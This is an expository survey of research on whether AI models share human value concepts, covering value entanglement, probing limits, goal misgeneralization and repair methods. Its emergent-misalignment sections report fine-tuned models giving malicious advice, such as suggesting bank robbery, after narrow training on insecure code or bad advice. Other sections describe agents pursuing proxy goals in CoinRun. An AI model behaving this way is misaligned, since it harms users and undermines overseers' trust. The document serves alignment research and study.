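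In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) compared models with data from people as well as with the theory. They told seven models to imagine being someone who greatly values, for example, power, and then gave them a standard questionnaire on ten values. They combined the answers into simulated populations and mapped which values went together. They rotated and scaled this map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then scored the match from 0 to 1. The best-matching population had the same proportions of dominant values as are found among people, and it scored 0.77 to 0.88 depending on the model. Correlations between values and behaviour, such as giving to charity, matched the human pattern less closely, with averages of 0.46 to 0.68 across models.

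The fitting step gives even unrelated maps a score above zero, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The prompts also included Schwartz's own descriptions of the values. The models can clearly reproduce how people with certain values tend to answer. That ability is useful to a learner, but it doesn't show how a model represents values when it hasn't been asked to play a role. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states.

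### Value entanglement

People call a kind deed, a correct sentence and an expensive watch "good", and they rarely confuse the three meanings. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish these meanings. They wrote 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each sentence, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for 68 sentences in all.

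One group of 67 native English speakers, recruited online, rated the sentences for morality, and another group of 67 rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.05, so people barely let one quality influence their judgment of the other. A second set of 68 sentences added an irrelevant background object, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega worn by the nurse at the kidney donation. People's moral ratings of the actions had a correlation of 0.05 with the objects' prices, as the researchers intended when they wrote the sentences.

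They then asked models for all three kinds of rating. A model that distinguished the three qualities would score near 1 in the second, third and fifth columns of the table, and near 0 in the fourth and sixth.

| Model | Moral ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Economic ratings with price | Economic ratings with people's moral ratings |
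|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings followed the morality of the action much more closely than the price of the object. Its grammar ratings also reflected morality. It gave −3.77 out of a possible 10 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

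A teacher who checked only this model's moral ratings would think it had learned very well. She might also be satisfied with its grammar ratings if she tested it on sentences about trains and the weather, which vary little in moral content. Only sentences that are grammatical but describe something terrible, or ungrammatical but describe something good, would reveal that the model's concept of "grammatical" differs from hers.

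Moral value affected the model's ratings of grammar and economic value, but grammatical errors and expensive watches had almost no effect on its moral ratings. The moral ratings alone therefore give no sign of an unusual moral concept. Whether the model shares our concept of moral value depends on what having a concept involves. If it only means sorting actions as people do, the model largely has the concept. But people also know what doesn't follow from a moral judgment. Someone who learns that a man is a fraud doesn't conclude that his watch is cheap. A learner uses the connections between its value concepts when it plans, so one that resembled Qwen2.5 7B might undervalue the property of people whose conduct it rated badly.

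Cho and colleagues found a similar overlap inside the models. They derived directions for the three kinds of value, and at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. When they reversed the moral part of the model's activity while it rated economic value, the correlation between its ratings and the real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Intervening in the middle layers also improved its grammar ratings. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments.

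The economic result is weaker, however, because the model was compared with shop prices rather than with people's ratings of the sentences' economic value. A model rating the sentence about the nurse could reasonably include the value of saving a life, and people might do the same. The grammar result is more secure because people answered the same question as the model. To test whether the model was simply reacting to unusual sentences, the researchers matched sentences for how predictable the model found them, and a correlation of 0.40 remained.

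Large closed models didn't show this problem in their ratings, but some smaller closed ones did, as the row for GPT-5.4 nano shows. The number of parameters made almost no difference. Base models had the same overlap as models with further training, so learning from text seems sufficient to cause it. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the many uses of the word "good". If so, the abundance of human writing about values partly confuses models as well as informing them.

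### What a high correlation can hide

A model's ratings can have a correlation of 0.97 with people's and still include serious mistakes. Suppose people rate half of 68 sentences at +9 and the other half at −9. A model that gives 67 of them the same rating as people and one the opposite rating would have a correlation of 0.97. Nothing suggests that Qwen2.5 7B did this, but the correlation alone doesn't rule it out. A learner that searches hard for the best plan could find the one case where its rating is the opposite of people's.

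Correlation also doesn't measure where a model draws the line between right and wrong. If people rate five actions at −8, −3, 0, 4 and 9, and a model rates them at 2, 3, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.4, the correlation is perfect even though the model rates all five as good. The mismatch seems to be milder in practice. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people's and models' average ratings were almost perfectly correlated, but the models' ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

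The 2026 paper examined the reasons behind such judgments. People and five models answered questions about someone who discloses information, including what motives the person had and whether they had a good character. The models reproduced some of the overall human pattern, but judged the disclosures kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly linked to judgments of character than they were in people. Two judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons will probably disagree in a case where only one of the reasons applies.

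Slightly changing a familiar case can also reveal such disagreements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few words or even a single letter. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". In another scenario, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56 on average, where higher means more moral. When the person instead paid off debts before buying food for their children, people's average rating fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81.

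GPT-4o-mini appears to have responded to how praiseworthy paying one's debts sounds, a cue that usually gives the right answer. It is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might well take the hungry children into account. But the example shows why a model's agreement with humans on published scenarios is weak evidence that it will agree with them on new ones. The model may have seen the originals, or many stories like them, during training.

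### Where a concept ends

Revealing the boundary of a concept directly is difficult, even with probing and steering, which examine a model's internals. For example, suppose the household robot's network records whether a table's surface is even and whether the table is free of crumbs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Table | Even surface | Free of crumbs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped | 1 | 1 | 2 |
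| Crumbs in view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloth over crumbs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher looking for the robot's concept of "clean" compares the first two tables. They differ equally in both features, so her probe adds the two numbers and sets the boundary halfway, at 1. It classifies both tables correctly, but the table with the cloth falls exactly on the boundary.

Steering doesn't help her either. If she adds 1 to both features while the robot looks at the table with crumbs, it will call that table clean whether it judges tables by their surfaces or by their crumbs. To tell which, she would have to change one feature at a time, and for that she must already suspect that the two don't always occur together. A successful steering experiment shows that a model uses something along the chosen direction, but the direction may combine several things that happened to occur together in the examples.

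Reblitz-Richardson's probes had a related problem on unfamiliar text. The study trained them on plain statements and tested them on the dilemmas, which read more like stories. They still scored the moral text above its neutral counterpart more than 95 per cent of the time, but for authority and loyalty, the boundary they had learned separated moral from neutral texts little better than chance. For example, suppose moral statements score 3 and neutral ones 1, so the probe puts its boundary at 2. If moral stories score 6 and neutral ones 4, the probe ranks every pair correctly but calls every story moral.

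This matters for a teacher because a learner that can identify the more harmful of two plans may still be unable to determine whether either is acceptable. The misplaced boundary belongs to the probe, and the model might have its own way of accounting for the difference between statements and stories, but we can't determine from the probe whether it does.

Even a probe's success on similar text should be interpreted with some caution. Each probe learned from 64 sentences, and the smallest model represented each sentence with 2,048 numbers. With so many numbers and so few sentences, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of sentences, even arbitrary ones, so only results on new sentences are informative. According to the paper, even a perfect score on 16 new sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

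### Which humans?

People in different cultures don't have quite the same moral concepts, so a model's concepts can match those of one group of teachers but not another. Cho and colleagues compared models with native English speakers. Yu, Yi and colleagues, who relied on psychologists' categories and labelled Reddit posts, warn that training mostly on English text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. If the raters come from the same societies as most of the text, this tilt will look like agreement with people in general.

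Other studies used less direct evidence from people. A language model wrote most of Reblitz-Richardson's sentences, and automatic checks, including another model's judgment, selected them. People had rated only the 30 scenarios in the second set. Abootorabi and colleagues' standard was Schwartz's theory, which he originally tested in 20 countries. Yehudai and colleagues gathered human correlations from many published studies and acknowledge that other samples could give different results.

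Fairness is one case where this choice can matter a lot. Recent versions of moral foundations theory divide fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned). Abootorabi and colleagues follow a version that groups equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty and authority. Yu, Yi and colleagues, however, averaged the questionnaire's equality and proportionality items into a single fairness score. When steering raised that score, the increase might have come from the equality items, the proportionality items or both.

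If Ann picked all the oranges and Ben only watched, some parents would give them equal cups of juice and others would give Ann more. Two models with the same fairness score could differ in the same way, and a parent could not tell from the score which model matched her own idea of a fair division.

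## Does a mismatch of concepts cause values to be learned wrongly?

Networks A and B scored high on similarity but generalized differently from the same two labels. A similarity score therefore can't show whether a mismatch of concepts leads a learner to the wrong values. Testing this requires changing how the learner represents things, or what it assumes about the teacher's representation, while keeping the feedback the same. Two studies from 2023 did this with small, artificial tasks.

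### A teacher who overlooks a shortcut

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) considers a teacher who plans with a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal. In its example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realize that the building is open, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers fast food.

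Let *R* be the rewards that represent her values, ζ the path she takes, *T* the true rules for where each action leads, and *T̃* the simplified rules she plans with. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she plans with *T* and infers only her rewards. The alternative is to infer her rewards and her construal together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) = P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*) / P(ζ).

Suppose the observer sees three trips. On the first, an open street leads to the bakery, and Alice goes there. On the other two, she could reach the bakery only through the unlocked building, and she buys fast food. Suppose also that nine times out of ten Alice chooses her favourite among the places she thinks she can reach, and that the observer initially considers the four accounts in the table equally likely.

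| Alice prefers | Does she know the building is open? | Chance of these three trips | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 83% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7% |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9% |

The standard learner considers only the two explanations in which she knows, so it is 90 per cent sure that she prefers fast food. The joint learner is 83 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery. Without the first trip, it would be only 36 per cent sure of the bakery, while the standard learner would be about 99 per cent sure of fast food. Modelling the construal can't supply missing evidence, but it makes the learner less confident when it is wrong.

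Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people walking through three small mazes, where some squares in the walls, called notches, were passable. The two methods did about equally well when the walker used the notches. In the hardest case, the walker overlooked them and so reached the preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The joint method still identified the right goal, while the standard method inferred the wrong one with high confidence. Both methods received the same feedback, so the error came entirely from the standard method's assumption about how the walker saw the maze.

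They also give a mathematical limit on the damage. The loss from ignoring the construal is at most

γ × *R*ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × *d*,

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, γ (between 0 and 1) is how much the next moment counts compared with this one, and *d* is the largest difference between the true and simplified rules. The limit grows quickly as the future counts for more, but it says little about the notches. Someone who takes an open square for a wall has the largest possible *d*, which is 2. If γ is 0.9 and *R*ₘₐₓ is 1, the limit is 180, although no two ways of behaving could differ by more than 20 in that setting. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the formula.

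In the last part of the study, 100 people watched replays of the same paths and judged what each walker knew and preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent were right about the preference. In the hardest one, 70 per cent were right, and the rest made the same mistake as the standard learner. People's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with the standard one, but each figure is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had warned participants that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment shows that people can allow for another person's construal, but not how often they would think to do so without a warning.

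### A robot without the feature that matters

The learner in these mazes had every distinction it needed, and it went wrong by assuming the teacher used them all. The researchers also gave the joint method a list of construals that included the right one. Andreea Bobu and colleagues have studied the opposite problem, in which a robot's set of possible features lacks something the person cares about.

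Suppose a robot carries juice across a room and represents routes only by their length. Its owner steers it from a 4-metre route over a pale rug to a 6-metre route around the rug. The robot can explain this only as a preference for longer routes, so it will make detours even in rooms without a rug. Inferring her construal would not help, because the robot cannot consider any construal that includes a rug. If she later lets it take the short way across a bare floor, no preference about length will fit both choices, which would at least suggest that a feature is missing.

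### Similarity judgments and harmful choices

Most modern learners have no explicit list of features, so they go wrong by degrees, by treating the wrong things as similar, rather than by missing a feature. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) varied a learner's similarity judgments and measured how well it then learned what people value.

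Their learners predict the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones. In a simple case with two scored actions, the prediction is

*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known scores, *p* is the similarity between those two actions, and *c* is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Suppose a teacher gives −10 both to stealing candy and to refusing to pay a taxi driver, and *p* is 0.6. The new action is taking money from a friend's wallet. If the learner shares the teacher's judgment that *c* is 0.8, it predicts −10. If its own *c* is 0.2, it predicts −2.5, and it would rather take the money than do something it scores at −5. Both learners reproduce the two scores they received exactly.

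For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions. Volunteers rated the similarity of every pair, and other volunteers scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, such as morality and honesty. Twenty language and text-embedding models then supplied similarity judgments for the learners. Each learner made 1,000 choices, each among ten actions drawn from a set of 25, and received an approximate human score after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had scored the action below 50.

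The table shows how closely a learner's performance was related to the match between its similarity judgments and people's. A positive number means that the measure was higher for learners with more human-like judgments.

| Quality | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
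| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, learners with more human-like judgments tended to make better choices for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how hard an action is depends on who does it. During learning, however, learners with more human-like judgments made slightly more bad choices for morality and three other qualities. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these choices were actions scored just below 50, and that the same learners made far fewer very bad choices.

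In a control experiment, one learner used people's similarity judgments, and another treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. Per 1,000 choices among new actions, the first made about 18 morally bad ones and the second about 438. In a further test, moving each model's similarity judgments step by step towards people's improved the performance of the learner that used them. Only the similarity judgments changed, so they must have caused the difference.

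However, people's similarity judgments may already reflect some of their values. Someone may judge stealing a coin to be similar to cheating a taxi driver partly because both are wrong, which would give the learner a head start. The effect was also much weaker when nine chat models chose actions directly, without a fixed table of similarities. Most of them made fewer than one immoral choice on average, and the correlation between human-like judgments and average score was only 0.1. A model that has already learned a lot about human morality has little to gain on a task this easy.

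### The coin that the agent ignored

A learner can also acquire the wrong goal even when it can observe the right feature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

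They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skill at dodging obstacles but used it to pursue a different goal. In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fit the training equally well, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds.

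The CoinRun agent may have lacked the concept of a coin as well as the motivation to collect it, even though the coin was on the screen. An agent that always finds its reward by running right may never need to distinguish a coin from the scenery. The network's critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, gave about the same estimates whether or not a coin was visible. In a later experiment with a similar agent, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline, and suggests that better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the gap.

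Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system misgeneralizes a goal only if it is capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning or a better prompt would get it to perform the task well. In one of their examples, the language model Gopher was given ten worked exercises in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When the user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It could do the addition, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

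In a second example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the new guide and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

### Lacking a concept or not acting on it

The two failures need different remedies, so it would help to tell them apart. In a later paper, Rane and colleagues describe what they regard as a real case of a missing concept, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Making the car pay more attention to pedestrians as it represented them would not have fixed this problem.

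Suppose the household robot has watched someone spread a cloth over crumbs, and the robot leaves the table as it is. The tests listed below could show why.

| Test | If it has no concept of hidden crumbs | If it has the concept but does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which covered tables have crumbs under them | It guesses, or goes by the surface | It answers correctly, provided that training has given it a reason to |
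| Correct it on ten tables with cloths | It lifts cloths but not newspapers | It lifts newspapers too |
| Look for an internal state that tracks hidden crumbs | No state predicts them in new cases | Some state does |
| Strengthen such a state artificially | There is nothing to strengthen | It may start to clean under covers |

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports something like the last test on an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. It identified parts of the network that seemed to track the cheese. Raising the activity of one of them at a chosen square drew the agent there, with an average probability of about 0.65 by the paper's measure. This is direct evidence that the network contains a feature that tracks the cheese and influences what the agent does. Moving the real cheese drew the agent more reliably, so the network must have had other ways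 of tracking it.

In such tests, a single success is enough to show that a model has a concept. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, because the model would have to fail under many different prompts, need about as much retraining as a model starting from scratch, and have no usable trace of the concept inside. Even then, researchers might have looked in the wrong place. For example, the language model whose grammar ratings followed the morality of a sentence had better information about grammar than its answers showed.

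Today's language models can rate the morality of actions almost exactly as people do, at least in fairly ordinary cases. When a model does something it would rate as wrong, a missing concept is not the most likely explanation.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of training on one subject can change which values a model acts on far outside that subject. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. If the model had only learned to write flawed code, the educational examples should have had the same effect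 as the original ones. It seems to have responded to whether the assistant was wronging the user.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. When someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

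The effect also appeared when the researchers supplied no bad answers and only rewarded a model for giving inaccurate ones. A reward is a single number and carries very little information. If it can still produce broad malice, the model probably already has a representation that the reward can activate, and does not build one from the feedback.

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder. Of about 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in the training text. Several others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from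 human writing, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other tendencies.

A model trained on insecure code was also easy to repair. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misbehaviour, and so did a similar amount of good advice about health. But the model that received health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. The general misbehaviour and the habit of writing insecure code therefore seem to be partly separate.

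This suggests that training generalizes at least partly along lines that people would recognize as good and bad. A learner with wholly alien concepts might also have changed in unexpected ways after training on flawed code, but it would be a strange coincidence if it had started to sound like a villain. That is encouraging about the learner's concepts, but its motives are a concern, because a model that can recognize wrongdoing can use that ability to do wrong more consistently.

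### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow training makes a model generally misaligned by eroding its earlier safety training, uncovering misalignment that was already there. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It showed little general misalignment before the narrow training and became about as misaligned as the ordinary version afterward.

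Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's representation of the question and its average representation of the training prompts. The trained model tended to give more evil answers to questions closer to the training prompts. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. However, they averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and used the best layer, which both tend to strengthen the correlation, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

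Distance can explain where the misbehaviour appears, but it explains less clearly why the answers become malicious. A model that only extended bad medical advice to similar questions might give bad advice about diet or exercise. To also suggest robbing banks, it has to treat bank robbery and bad medical advice as alike in some respect, and an obvious candidate is that both are wrong. So the distance explanation may be compatible with the model having humanlike value concepts.

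Other results from Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a single line from good to bad. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction for bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction for insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3 per cent. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also roughly halved the effect on average.

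Adding one or a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of a question could also change the answers, though such stray characters don't affect a person's sense of right and wrong. A model's average evil rating varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on which tokens were added.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil, the answers showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. This is evidence against a persona that applies equally to every question, though perhaps not against one that some questions bring out more than others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account. It extracts a set of directions before anyone has made the model misbehave, so they are a better candidate for a cause than directions found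 afterwards. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model instead loses some of its ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes a test in which harmful training would continue while a second objective preserved the other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, collapse would not be necessary for the misalignment.

How humanlike the generalization looks also depends on what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues chose questions likely to bring out misbehaviour, counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, and replaced incoherent answers with new ones, so a change that made no sense in human terms would not have raised the score. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sorted by hand the features that changed most during this kind of training. Manipulation and sarcasm became stronger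 while refusal and empathetic language became weaker, as the persona account predicts. But most of the features concerned things like the structure of the prompt and had no apparent connection with good or bad behaviour.

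## Can the mismatch be found and repaired?

A conceptual mismatch does much less harm if the teacher and the learner can find it before the learner acts on it. Researchers have tried training models to sort things as people do, teaching people the concepts a machine uses, and building learners that notice when a goal has become ambiguous and ask about it.

### Training vision models on human similarity judgments

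Wynn and colleagues found that learners made better choices as their similarity judgments became more like people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to bring large vision models' similarity judgments closer to people's. Collecting human answers about every picture would be too expensive, so they built a surrogate model to generate answers in place of people's.

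They started with odd-one-out answers about pictures of 1,854 objects, and with a vision model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, *x*. They then fitted a linear map,

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*,

so that similarities between the new lists would reproduce people's answers, including how divided people were. If seven people in ten would pick the dog, the surrogate should give the dog a probability of about 70 per cent. On test questions it matched people's answers 61.7 per cent of the time. The estimated ceiling was 66.7 per cent, because people often disagree with one another.

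The researchers used the surrogate to sort ImageNet's training pictures into clusters. They drew sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and trained other vision models to give the same answers as the surrogate. To test the result, they collected new judgments from 473 people.

| What the question is about | Models' accuracy before | Models' accuracy after | Agreement among people |
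|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than people do because the right answer is the one most people gave, and individuals often choose differently. The biggest gains came in broad categories. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, but after training it placed them near other animals. The models also became less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. Accuracy at learning a new category from a single labelled picture improved in 32 of 40 tests, so the models should generalise a teacher's correction more sensibly.

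Performance on fine distinctions stayed below the human level, and the household robot needs such a distinction to tell a clean table from a covered one. The linear map can only reweight and mix what the original model already represents, so the surrogate can't gain a distinction that is missing from that model's activity. The surrogate also passes its mistakes to every model trained on its answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the models became much more similar to one another, so an error they all took from the surrogate could look like convergence.

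They also acknowledge that their models ignore context, that people and cultures differ, and that human judgment has flaws that a model should not copy. Context matters a lot for values. For example, someone laying out plates would see a table with a cloth over crumbs as similar to a polished table, while someone worried about mice would see it as similar to a table with crumbs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

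People could instead learn the machine's concepts, as in Cappelen and Dever's "integration". A teacher who understood the robot's concept of "clean" would know where to correct it. The best test so far used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's strongest grandmasters.

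They looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. A concept was a direction in the network's internal space along which the chosen line scored consistently higher (or lower, if the plan was to avoid something).

This produced many candidates, so the researchers tested which ones they could teach to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Another step removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain after both steps.

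Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Three of the players had 12 puzzles per round and the fourth had 16. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

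In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's defences, then retreated. The grandmaster, who had moved the bishop straight to the final square, solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards. Another concept, which involved valuing space over captured pieces, didn't transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

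The results suggest that people can learn some machine concepts from a few examples. But all four players received the lesson, and the later puzzles were different, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain. The researchers also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, at least to another network, so they probably discarded the most alien ones, though they also discarded many that applied to only one position.

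Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's concepts help it win and anyone can check who won. People have no such reason to defer to a machine's concept of harm. They would want to learn it to find its faults, and a few good examples might not reveal them.

### New words for people and machines

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for the concepts that people and machines don't share. Some words would name human concepts that machines need to learn, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. If researchers call a machine's internal state "sentiment", they may assume it works like human sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that they still have to find out how the state works.

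They considered the objection that larger models will close the gap without help. They replied that a single meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically for no reason people can follow, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. The first point describes faults in current models, which might disappear. The second seems stronger for concepts like AlphaZero's than for everyday value concepts, which models meet constantly in human text.

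One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't include the word. In one test, a model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number. A new word for "varied" greatly increased that chance. Another word captured what the model itself rated as a good answer. When the model was asked for a tiramisu recipe and told to make its answer extremely "not good" in this sense, it refused, because it tended to give refusals low ratings.

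In a follow-up experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a model what its new words meant, then tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced on average 92 per cent of the intended change in behaviour, and the model's longer explanations produced 83 per cent. For a word that made the model say "like" more often, the explanation produced only 32 per cent.

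One of the model's synonyms for a word meaning "in a single sentence" was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and had a similar effect on a different model. No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief". An explanation can therefore pass this test by having the right effect on the machine, even if it gives people the wrong idea of the concept. A teacher who wanted to check the robot's concept of "clean" would also have to use the explanation to predict what the robot will classify as clean, and then check her predictions.

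### A learner that asks what its goal means

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that any values fit any behaviour, has worked on learners that extend a concept when circumstances change. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, describes this as safely carrying a concept defined in one context into a more general one. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he places the cases on a continuum. At one end, a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. At the other end are extreme changes of ontology, like those in the diamond example, where the right extension may be unclear.

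Armstrong and his colleagues tested the idea on *CoinRun*, the game whose agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin was not at the end, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin.

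After this single answer and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the ordinary agent. Another version, which received no answer and pursued the average of the two goals, collected it in 65.4 per cent.

This shows that one answer can correct a goal if the learner has the right alternatives. But the algorithm is proprietary, the experiment used only one game, and the agent could explore levels where the coin was already separated from the end of the level. A learner can't rely on meeting the important cases safely before it has to act.

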